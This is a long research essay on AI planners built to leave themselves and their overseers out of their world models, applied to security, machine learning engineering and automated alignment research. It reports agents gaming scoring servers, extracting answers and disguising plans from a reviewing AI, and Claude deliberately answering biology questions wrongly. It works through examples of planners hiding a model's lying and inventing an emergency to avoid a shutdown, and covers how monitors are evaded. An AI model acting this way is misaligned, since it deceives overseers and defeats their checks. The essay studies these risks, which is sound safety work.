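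Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at hacking as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the released model, and a version trained with the security material and tasks left in, on recently disclosed flaws in real software. For each flaw, each model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working attack.

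The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%, while the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. The share of the improvement over Kimi K3 that survived the cuts was

(81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 83%.

The loss looks larger if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. For comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%.

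One explanation is that the model rebuilt much of the skill from general knowledge. Attacking a program requires reading code closely and predicting what the computer will do with unexpected input, and ordinary programming teaches both. If so, removing a subject may not remove the ability when related subjects remain.

The result has other possible explanations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so the cuts came too late to remove what the older model had learned. The filter may also have missed some material. The test supplies the source code and a hint, so it may depend more on programming than on specialist knowledge. A test in which the model had to find the flaws itself might show a larger loss.

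Rathi and Radford's filtering of medicine had a much larger effect, which they measured in training compute. They filtered the pretraining data, whereas Moonshot started with a trained model. Medical knowledge may also be harder to reconstruct, because it includes many facts that a model cannot infer from other subjects. But the two results use different measures, and a model can need far more compute to reach a given level of performance while losing only a few points on a particular test.

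One model and one test cannot separate these explanations. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Alibaba have also released models with reduced hacking abilities. Comparing those models in the same way would show whether Moonshot's loss is typical. Filtering one model's training data from the start and another's only at the end would show how much the timing matters. Moonshot's cuts left computing itself in place, so they provide little evidence about the much broader omission of training a planner in a world without computers.

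A small loss is good for a self-omitting planner's performance but could be bad for safety. A planner that can work out how to attack software from a general knowledge of programming might also work out how developers monitor and shut down AI systems. It could not work out by general reasoning alone that it runs on server 7 or that a particular engineer can switch it off. It would have to read such facts somewhere, and a security agent's job is to search other people's systems for information the owners meant to keep hidden.

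## Automated alignment research

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. AI agents that automate this work propose a training method or a test, run the experiment, read the results and decide what to try next. An agent that repairs a training run works in much the same way, but alignment research is about the subjects a self-omitting planner leaves out, namely AI systems, how developers train and correct them, and how people judge them. An agent doing alignment research may have to study its overseers, whom a datacenter planner might just come across in a log.

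### Why STEM AI cannot do this work

Hubinger compared 11 proposals and ruled out only one, STEM AI, for alignment research. STEM AI trains only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics. He wrote that it "can't be used to do alignment work", because its safety comes from not reasoning about people at all, including how to align an AI with them.

He saw a danger in this even if the STEM AI itself is safe, because it could advance technology without advancing alignment. For example, if it designs much better computer chips, developers can use them to train more powerful AI systems, but the chips don't make those systems more likely to be aligned.

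Hubinger suggested that it might help if a developer whose STEM AI gave it a decisive lead spent heavily on aligning other kinds of AI. The STEM AI could also focus on technology that assists alignment research, such as whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a human brain), but he thought it quite unclear how feasible or helpful this use of the AI would be.

His objection applies to domain omission that removes human behaviour, not to label or instance omission. A 2026 experiment at Anthropic also suggests that some alignment research has very little to do with people.

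### Anthropic's automated researchers

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, with two AI models. A weak model stands in for the people and a strong model for the future system. The weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model only copies the weak model, it will be no better. Researchers hope it will instead learn what the labels were meant to convey and outperform the weak model.

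Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) measures success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. Let W be the weak model's score, S the strong model's score after training with the weak model's help, and C the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chat replies. The weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

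The experiment used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with about half a billion weights and a student with about four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own sandbox, a forum for sharing findings, code storage and a server that returned the PGR for submitted predictions. Each also received a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. With the made-up scores above, the researchers' result would correspond to 64.6% accuracy and the agents' to 79.4%.

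The agents needed some direction, but not much. Without the different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached not quite three times the researchers' score. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe five of the methods that the agents found:

| How the method works | PGR |
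|---|---|
| Trusts the teacher's labels more where they agree with a pattern inside the student, then rewards the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
| Estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and corrects it using the student's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar texts | 0.75 |
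| Trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Measures how much the student learns from each example, and relies less on labels from which it learns little | 0.62 |

The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents. The researchers spent a combined 14 working days tuning existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

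Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's researchers applied the two leading methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the best result from human-tuned methods. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied on the student model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

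Wen and colleagues then applied the method that had scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect their way of getting the model's opinion was too crude, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of particular models and data.

The agents also tried to game the scoring. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some trained the same method repeatedly with different random starting values and kept the best result.

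The agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. If the chat test has 1,000 questions, correcting one answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR by 0.1 / 20 = 0.005, so an agent can learn the correct answer by changing one prediction and seeing which way the score moves. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and concluded that people still need to inspect both the results and the methods. It also stressed that the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measures success.

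### What the agents had to represent

Every method in the table depends on facts about the teacher, the student or the labels. The agents needed to know how small language models make mistakes, how training on unreliable labels changes a model, and what the server rewarded. They did not seem to need to know what hardware Claude runs on, what its code looks like or who could switch it off, because how well a method trains Qwen does not depend on who devised it.

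The experiment hardly involved human behaviour either. The main task concerned which chat replies are better, but an agent could treat each judgement as a label, A or B, and work with how confident and consistent the labels were. A planner without a model of people could probably do much of this research, though it would need to understand machine learning to do any of it. Hubinger's objection is therefore too broad as a claim about all alignment work. However, the experiment uses a weak model in place of people, so someone still has to judge whether its results apply to people.

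The forum complicates instance omission because the agents were copies of one model that read each other's findings, and a self-omitting planner is supposed to leave out its copies. Designers could present the findings as a collection of anonymous papers, but would not want to discard them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a follow-up experiment in which removing the forum reduced the agents' progress on one problem from 23.3% of the possible improvement to 17.1%, though each arrangement was tried only once.

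In the follow-up, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. For all ten, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. It also beat the best human idea on the seven problems for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

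Chen and colleagues published the outline of the briefing that each agent received. The briefing defined the behaviour to fix, explained the scoring, listed the tests with the model's current scores, mentioned a further hidden test and set out the rules, including a limit on computing. An agent could follow it without knowing anything about its own hardware. One rule did concern the agent, which could not use text it had written itself as training data. Designers could express the same rule without mentioning the agent by allowing text only from the model in training and from approved public sources.

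Omission would have prevented some of the cheating in these experiments, but not the most effective kind. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI system reviewing its proposal would approve it. A planner with no reviewer in its world model could not have planned this. In 26, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. This was the only kind of cheating that reached the top three, and it requires no knowledge of overseers. Extracting answers from the scoring server doesn't require that knowledge either, because a planner has to model the score to improve it.

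### When the agent studies itself or its successor

Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to an AI aligning its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten kinds of bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because the early version had already received some alignment training and 65% was the best of many attempts to raise the score on that same audit.

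The designers did not need to tell Sonnet 5 that it was training a relative, and could have called the other model "Model B". But a planner doing this work needs a detailed account of how Model B responds to training, and if the two models have a similar design and history, much of that account also applies to the planner.

The experiment also rejected training data that made the model more likely to notice when it was being tested. To meet this requirement, a planner has to represent that developers test AI models and that the models sometimes notice. If developers are testing the planner too, it already has most of what it would need to work that out, and lacks only a label identifying it as one of these models.

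Leaving out the label can even give a planner a reason to falsify its research. Suppose a planner scores one point for each experiment its project completes. The project has 100 experiments left and uses agents called Model A to run them. The planner is Model A but does not know it. It discovers that Model A sometimes lies to users. It predicts that if it reports this, the developers will withdraw Model A and people will complete only 20 of the experiments. Reporting the problem scores 20 and hiding it scores 100, so the planner hides it.

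Instance omission could prevent this if the world model described Model A as something to study and left out its role in running the project. In that world model, reporting the lie would not reduce the number of experiments. The designers would have to keep information about Model A's behaviour separate from information about its role, which would be difficult if the records of its behaviour came from its work on the project.

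A smaller problem is that a model taking a test written by a planner may recognise it as a test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, imagine an agent that puts a test for secret scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away. They add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. If a planner writes a test for a copy of itself, the copy might recognise the style and realise that the situation is artificial. A planner that does not know it is testing a copy has no reason to disguise its style. Designers who foresee this problem could have another system rewrite every test.

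### When the research is about overseers' mistakes

Some alignment research is about the people who judge AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. Researchers hope to help people supervise such work by dividing it into easier questions, or by having two AI systems debate the answer while a person judges.

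Improving these methods requires knowledge of how judges go wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of arithmetic errors but only 20% of bad assumptions. A planner designing a better review process should direct reviewers' attention to assumptions, but it could also use the same figures to decide where to hide a flaw. Domain omission fails here if it removes knowledge of human behaviour, which the planner needs for the task. Hubinger's objection fits this kind of alignment work best.

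With instance omission, the planner could study reviewers in general while its model leaves out its own reviewers. This protects less than omitting the planner's own hardware does, because knowing which errors most reviewers miss tells the planner a lot about its own reviewers, whereas knowing how servers work does not tell it which server it runs on. A planner that does not represent its own reviewers has no reason to deceive them in particular, but it might still deceive them by accident if its goal rewarded persuading readers in general. Designers would therefore have to keep persuasion out of the goal.

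Even a planner with no knowledge of people can make errors that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an agent on human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors that reviewers can see and 50 that they cannot, and training removes 45 of the visible ones. The total falls from 100 to 55, but the share that reviewers cannot see rises from 50% to 91%. Kumar and Garrabrant described a similar pressure in their argument against modelling people. This pressure comes from how developers train the agent, so leaving the developers out of its world model does not remove it.

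### Can alignment research be done in the third person?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that an AI needs strong situational awareness to do alignment research. He asks how much it needs to know about its wider circumstances to study, for example, another model's internal workings. He also points out that the field may have a long-term goal, such as a future with aligned AI systems, even if the individual AIs contributing to it don't all have that goal. An agent could work on a limited task with a result due soon.

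Carlsmith's account of how people evaluate research strengthens this case. Some research aims to improve a number, as the PGR experiment did. Some resembles ordinary science, in which people judge a hypothesis by whether it fits the data and predicts new results. He calls the rest conceptual research, because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it. He is most hopeful about automating the experimental work, which could help with the conceptual work. Experiments also suit a self-omitting planner best. If a planner finds that a certain kind of training makes a model more honest, people can check the finding by training the model again, and neither the finding nor the check requires the planner to know what it is itself.

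Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, argues that the subject matter of alignment research makes it dangerous to automate. An AI doing this research has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI systems could fail. "There's just so many dangerous domains you've got to operate in to do alignment," he said.

Carlsmith agrees that alignment research covers more dangerous subjects than narrower kinds of science. But he argues that leading AI systems will already have been trained on internet text about these subjects, and he thinks the added risk of using them for alignment research is worth taking. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary AI systems, but it doesn't apply to a self-omitting planner. If developers have worked hard to keep a planner ignorant of these subjects, teaching it about them for one project would undo most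 of the benefit.

Others worry more about the kind of thinking that research requires than about its subjects. Carlsmith reports a view, broadly endorsed by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, that some research works only if the researcher keeps asking what it is trying to do and why. An AI that asks this might decide it wants something other than what its developers intended. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that beyond some level of ability, a mind starts "reflecting on itself and pulling itself together". Carlsmith does not analyse these arguments in depth, but notes that they imply strong predictions about which kinds of science an AI could do without starting to scheme.

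The argument seems to conflate asking whether a step serves the research goal with asking whether to keep that goal. When Anthropic's agents had a doubtful idea, they often designed a small experiment to test it before committing to a long one. This requires asking the first question, which a planner can do without representing itself. Nothing in the PGR experiment required asking the second, and it is unknown whether more open-ended research would.

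The difficulty of weighing evidence is a better argument against third-person research. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which copies of one AI, Agent N, work with people to study the next, Agent N+1. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If this probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

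Suppose the assessor initially thinks it equally likely that Agent N+1 is scheming or not. It then receives ten reassuring papers, each of which would be twice as likely to appear if Agent N+1 were not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth no more than one paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming is 33%. Copies of one agent are especially likely to share such an assumption because they have the same weights and training.

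An assessor under label omission can allow for this if it knows that Agent N wrote all ten papers. It reads them, finds no mistakes and treats its reading as one more independent check. If this check counts for as much as a paper, the odds against scheming rise to 4 to 1 and the estimated probability of scheming falls from 33% to 20%. But the assessor is also Agent N, so it is likely to miss whatever the writers missed. It can't see that its check is worth very little unless it knows that it is Agent N.

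Designers could tell the assessor to give its own reading little weight, or leave the final assessment to people. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to do most of this weighing in the early stages of automation and AI agents to take over more of it later. At either stage, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

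## Doing this work without a planner that models itself

Machine learning engineering, security testing and alignment research all require detailed knowledge of computers and AI systems. Developers who still want a self-omitting planner could use label omission, where the planner knows how AI systems work but nothing marks any of them as the planner itself. Alternatively, instead of using one planner for the whole job, they could divide the work among narrow tools and have people or fixed programs combine the results.

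### Describing a system to itself

Byrnes thought that an oracle with only third-person knowledge of itself could help even with self-improvement. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he imagined developers holding up "a giant mirror", telling the oracle that the mirror shows a self-unaware AI oracle, and asking how scientists might improve this type of system. They could also record the oracle doing a calculation and feed the recording back to it as data. The oracle would study itself as it studies any other machine, and people would decide which of its suggestions to implement.

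This part of his claim looks sound. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models it relies on, and its search did not need to represent that it relies on them. Most questions about how to improve an AI system have the same answer no matter which system answers them.

Byrnes expected the oracle's picture of itself to be rough, because to predict its own answers exactly it would have to simulate itself, including the simulation, and so on without end. A system with no concept of itself also has no concept of receiving a question, so developers would need ordinary software to turn each question into a search of the world model and write out the result.

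Keeping the label out is harder. Byrnes hoped that designers could flag some of the program's variables as knowledge about the world and others as knowledge about the program, then prove mathematically that the two never mix. He noted that a race condition could mix them by accident. This is a common software bug in which the result of a calculation depends on which of two operations finishes first, so what should be pure calculation ends up containing information about the physical machine.

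### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah replied that a system often predicts the world better if it knows it affects the world. If so, training a system to predict well will tend to give it that knowledge, whether or not its designers want it to. Byrnes had offered a descendant of the language model GPT-2 and a system modelled on the human neocortex as examples of self-unaware designs. Shah thought either could become self-aware, and said the neocortex example sounded like a description of humans. He did not see how anyone could tell in advance which systems would stay self-unaware.

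Byrnes answered that he wanted to exclude a system's belief that it is a predictive model running on some hardware somewhere. A system with that belief can be a problem even without an accurate self-model, because it can look through news stories about AI projects to find out which hardware it runs on. He proposed searching a vast space of predictive programs for the one that best fits the internet. If designers did this right, he suggested, the chosen program might not know what it was doing, and might miss even blatant connections between its own processing and the world.

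Shah responded that "we have no idea how to do this". He accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, so the dispute was only about whether anybody could build one. Byrnes did not offer a method. He said that his arguments were not airtight and that he would look for a more rigorous version.

About three and a half years later, Rubi and Johannes reached a similar position in a post about oracles. They describe an oracle whose world model includes the system it runs on, but which does not identify that system as itself. They think an oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions would be ideal for safety, but is unlikely to arise by default, and they do not know how to train one. Developers could try to find and remove the part of a network that holds its self-conception, or censor the training data. Rubi and Johannes expect such removal to be hard to do reliably and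 warn that it may hurt performance. They add that a system might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

Such an inference can require very little data. Another commenter on Byrnes's post had worked for a company that sold advertising insights and removed personal details from its customer records to meet the European legal standard. Staff later found that they could still narrow any record down to about three people. In principle, ten yes-or-no clues can single out one machine among 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a planner that works in a datacenter will come across far more than ten.

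Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data was very hard and proposed a different approach. To learn how its decisions affect the world, a system needs both a record of its own internal steps and knowledge of what those steps cause. He would withhold only the record, which makes the problem one of secure hardware and software design.

His solution suits an oracle better than a planner, because an oracle does not have to represent its outputs, while a planner must represent its actions to compare them. Designers would therefore have to let the planner see which commands it sent while hiding the computation that chose them. The commands alone can reveal a lot, as the ten-server planner's logs did. For example, if commands arrive late whenever one group of machines is busy, a planner that investigates the delay will suspect that group.

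### What language models infer about themselves

Tests give some idea of how readily language models infer their own circumstances when nobody tries to prevent it. eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test* describes a March 2025 test in which Apollo Research gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a reason to do badly at biology. In one version, Claude mentioned in 33% of runs that it was being evaluated. Models that did not write out their reasoning first mentioned this in 1% of runs or fewer.

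In one run, Claude had read that a high biology score would prevent deployment. It reasoned that it was being tested for deployment and should not show too much biological knowledge, so it wrote several wrong answers. It then decided that the exercise was probably a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly. Claude had applied a rule about high-scoring models to itself and planned around it, which label omission is supposed to prevent.

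In 2025, models did less well on a broader set of eleven situational awareness challenges, and the leading models passed only three.

By late 2026, models suspected much more often that they were being tested. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a November study in which OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions OpenAI examined from Codex, its coding agent. Every model therefore voiced the suspicion at least 2.4 times as often in the test as in real use, which made it some evidence of a test, although the models also raised many false alarms.

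Google's newest model shows the same trend. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this changes its behaviour. He also quotes Google admitting that it cannot rule out that the model is approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness at which, without added safeguards, it could evade human oversight.

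These results do not show that a planner built without the label would recover it. All the models were trained on a great deal of text about AI, and their developers train them to answer as a named assistant, so they had the label from the start. It is also easier for a model to suspect a test than to work out which machine it runs on. But the results make it unlikely that label omission will come about by itself, and a developer who adapts an existing language model for planning would start with a system that has the label.

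### What label omission still protects

Even if the developers keep the planner from ever learning which machine it runs on, it may still have a reason to prevent that machine's shutdown.

A hypothetical planner manages computing jobs and scores one point for every hour of computing it completes on time. One job needs 100 hours on a cluster, a group of linked machines, and is due in 100 hours, but the operators intend to shut the cluster down after 80. The planner can move the job to another cluster beforehand, which takes 10 hours of computing and leaves 90 for the job. Or it can invent an emergency so that the operators keep the cluster on, which takes 5 hours and leaves 95. After this job, the planner has 300 hours of other jobs to manage on other machines. The planner itself runs on the first cluster and will stop permanently when that cluster is shut down.

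| World model | Move the job | Invent an emergency | Gain from inventing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label omission | 90 + 300 = 390 | 95 + 300 = 395 | 5 |
| Nothing omitted | 90 + 0 = 90 | 95 + 300 = 395 | 305 |

Under label omission, the planner invents the emergency without identifying the cluster as its own hardware. It would do the same for a distant cluster, because it protects the cluster only to get the job done. Label omission therefore leaves a motive to resist shutdown whenever the planner's own hardware is useful for its task, as it often will be in datacenter operations and machine learning engineering.

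The motive to make a false report is much weaker under label omission, though. If the designers deduct 10 points for false reports, the planner under label omission moves the job, while the planner with the full model still invents the emergency. The first planner values the machine only at what it would cost to replace, but a planner that knows it will stop with the cluster also counts everything it could do later. The deduction doesn't always prevent false reports under label omission. If the other cluster is full, letting the shutdown happen gives 80 hours for this job, the gain from the false report rises to 15, and the planner makes the report despite the deduction.

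Label omission should also make tests more trustworthy, because a planner that doesn't know it is the system under test has no reason to behave well just to pass. This benefit lasts only until the planner works out what it is, so the rise in models' suspicions matters here.

A strict planner that has such a plan available will choose it only if it scores best. Today's language models do not work that way, and their training can make them reject plans that would help with a task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. Google has built such tests from ordinary coding tasks in its own research code, where doing the task gives the model a chance to tamper with a safeguard.

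Argon is not a self-omitting system, and its knowledge of itself may even have restrained it. In reasoning quoted by Mowshowitz, Argon considered hijacking a compiler but rejected the idea because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This is a fragile reason to behave well, because it depends on the model expecting people to find out. UK AISI called the results of its own sabotage tests encouraging, but warned that sophisticated models might commit sabotage only when confident of success. Such restraint is also not universal. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work and that the company cannot yet explain why.

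If developers rely on a system to reject these plans, its safety depends on its goals and training. Omission was originally attractive because the system would be safe even if those were slightly wrong.

### Rejecting thoughts about the agent itself

A December 2023 proposal for agents built on a language model would filter out the model's references to itself while the agent works. Each time the model writes a thought, another call to the same model checks whether the thought refers to the model. If it does, the agent discards the thought and generates a new one.

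Some thoughts, such as "prevent internet outages", protect an agent without mentioning it. The agent therefore has to explain its actions, in the hope that the explanations will expose any self-reference. The explanations go into a memory that the agent can add to but not erase. The checker inspects this memory after every action and shuts the agent down if it finds a reference to the agent.

A model that misreads a sentence once is likely to misread it again. This weakens the argument, made by the proposal's author, that repeated checks would make a self-reference ever less likely to survive. If a checker misses a self-reference 20% of the time, its chance of missing the same one ten times is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, but only if its misses are independent.

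The author used the same model in both roles so that the writer could never be more capable than the checker, but this also gives them the same blind spots. AISI has raised this concern about using one model to monitor another from the same family. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%.

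The filter would also let the false emergency through. "Keep the cluster on until the job ends" does not refer to the agent, and neither does an honest explanation of why the job needs the cluster.

The author conceded that such an agent is not very useful if it has a body or must deal with other agents, though it could write code for a system that does. An opponent could make the agent destroy itself by telling it about itself. In cybersecurity, an attacker might disable a defending agent by leaving a file that describes it. The author thought the design could work for research and programming where nobody is trying to defeat it, but had no solution for an agent that builds another agent without the filter.

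*No-self as an alignment target* proposes that alignment should aim for models to have no self, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. A benchmark could prompt a model to think of itself as a self, then measure how much it writes before it accepts being shut down. The proposal would discourage a model from acting on a self-concept, but its world model would still contain the facts about its hardware and developers.

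### Training worlds without modern technology

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes omitting much more. Agents would grow up in simulated worlds without modern technology, usually fantasy worlds with magic instead. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might resemble Minecraft or a convincing virtual reality. The agents would lack even the words for ideas like computation and simulation. Cannell compares them to a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato.

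Cannell wanted to use these worlds to test agents, which would mostly live and die in the simulation. Human judges would watch whether the agents helped one another, and the agents would never learn that anyone was scoring them. Developers could then compare designs before using any in the real world.

This is domain omission, and an agent that has no information about computers cannot repair a training run. In a later discussion of a similar plan, one person asked how a system with no information about people or computers could produce useful digital goods, and whether it might deduce that both exist from its other data. The plan's supporter suggested that it could produce detailed 3D landscapes and new board games. For work such as medical research, the supporter recommended narrow systems that are not agents. Datacenter operations and alignment research are much less like designing a board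 game than medical research is.

Cannell also noticed that an agent can suspect a test without knowing about computers. Many human societies came to believe that life is a trial followed by reward or punishment. An agent with such a religion would have a reason to act kindly whatever it wanted, so the judges could learn little from its good behaviour. Cannell considered this a bigger problem in designing the worlds than stopping agents from hacking their way out.

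### Dividing the work among narrow tools

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a limited task, rather than as a single general agent. Together, the services could do what people want from a general agent, including developing new services. Services would improve other services under human direction, so no single system would have to improve itself.

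The repair of a training run shows how such a division might work.

| Part | What it receives | What it produces | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis tool | Losses and other measurements from the run | Possible causes, with probabilities | The budget and the researcher |
| Coding tool | One suspected cause and the training code | An edit and a test for it | The schedule and other projects |
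| Forecasting tool | A proposed rollback and records of past ones | Its cost and chance of success | How the code works |
| Fixed program | Approved edits and a spending limit | Test results | Everything else |
| Researcher | All the results | A decision | Nothing |

None of the tools compares plans for the whole repair, so none has a reason to keep the project's machines running. Each tool gets only the information its own task requires, which makes instance omission much easier to maintain. Domain omission is even possible for the forecasting tool, which can treat a training run as a curve that sometimes jumps, but not for the coding tool, which still needs knowledge of machine learning.

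AlphaEvolve already has some of this structure, since a fixed program scores what its language models propose. But when a commenter brought up Drexler's AI services, Byrnes said he expected a single system that learned from the whole internet to leave "little narrow AI services in the dust".

Developers have largely done what he expected, and now use the same general models for diagnosis, coding and forecasting. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* describes a team of Argon agents that analysed memory use across Google's datacenters and applied improvements. The improvements freed over 300 tebibytes of memory (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), and Google expects the total to reach at least 500. Developers can give a general model a narrow job by limiting its instructions and permissions, but the model still contains information about datacenters, AI developers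 and itself.

A tool trained for only one task would actually be narrower. Hubinger discusses also training such a tool to halt in situations too different from its training. If it halts during offline design, a person can look at the unusual case the next morning. But serious failures in live operation are often unusual, so the tool would tend to stop when engineers most needed it.

### Microscope AI

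Microscope AI, another design that Hubinger compared, has no AI agent. Developers train a model to predict some body of data and use transparency tools to check that it is not pursuing goals of its own. They then use the same tools to study what the model has learned about the data, and people act on what they find. The idea draws on the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compared examining a trained network to looking through a telescope, which teaches the viewer about the stars as well as the telescope.

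For example, engineers could train a model on the records of thousands of training runs. They might inspect the model, find that a certain measurement rises shortly before a loss spike, and add an alarm for that measurement. The model would never propose a repair or send a command.

Hubinger thought this might be enough for AI research. He grouped it with running a company, as work that depends on a few high-quality decisions, where paying a person to make each one is fairly cheap. He did not think this would suit low-level decisions that are too numerous for people to make.

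His description fits only part of the AI research that laboratories now do. High-level planning is a very small share of what OpenAI's agents produce. Microscope AI could help researchers choose a direction, but a person or another system would have to do the work that follows.

It also depends on a distinction between models that search and models that don't, which may not hold. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" has to do some kind of search. Hubinger concluded that designers would have to rule out such questions, get the answers without a search, or find some other way to make them safe. The transparency tools would also have to detect a search before it could evade detection.

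### What human steps cost

The cost of keeping people between the tools depends on how many decisions the work requires and how long it can wait for them. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. If its staff did nothing except approve the agents' decisions, each eight-hour agent-workday would get

480 minutes / 3.1 ≈ 155 minutes

of human attention, enough for 31 decisions at five minutes each. An agent that reads logs and edits code makes many more choices than that in eight hours. People could approve only the most important ones, and someone would have to decide in advance which those are.

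A week of review hardly matters in chip design, because a new chip takes so long to manufacture. During an outage, six approvals that take ten minutes each keep customers waiting an extra hour. Delay is worse when defending a network, because an attacker can use the time.

Fixed programs are faster than people but can follow only the steps their designers foresaw. They work for testing kernels, where every candidate goes through the same procedure. They work less well for open-ended research, and Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did worse when they had to follow a set workflow.

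Human steps also limit how much faster the whole job can become. If tools make half of a ten-day project ten times as fast, the project still takes 5.5 days. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, that humans remain involved, and that the company found no significant speedup in the whole process. Human steps may be one reason, although limited computing power could have the same effect.

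### When the parts add up to a planner

Narrow tools can together form a planner even if none of them is a planner on its own. Suppose an engineer has a tool that predicts how a given change will affect a training run. The engineer writes a short script that gets a prediction for each of 1,000 changes and makes the change with the best predicted score. The tool and the script together are a planner, with the tool as its world model.

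An engineer choosing from the same predictions by hand would also consider things the score leaves out. If the best-scoring change switched off an alarm, the engineer might ask why, but the script would make the change without checking.

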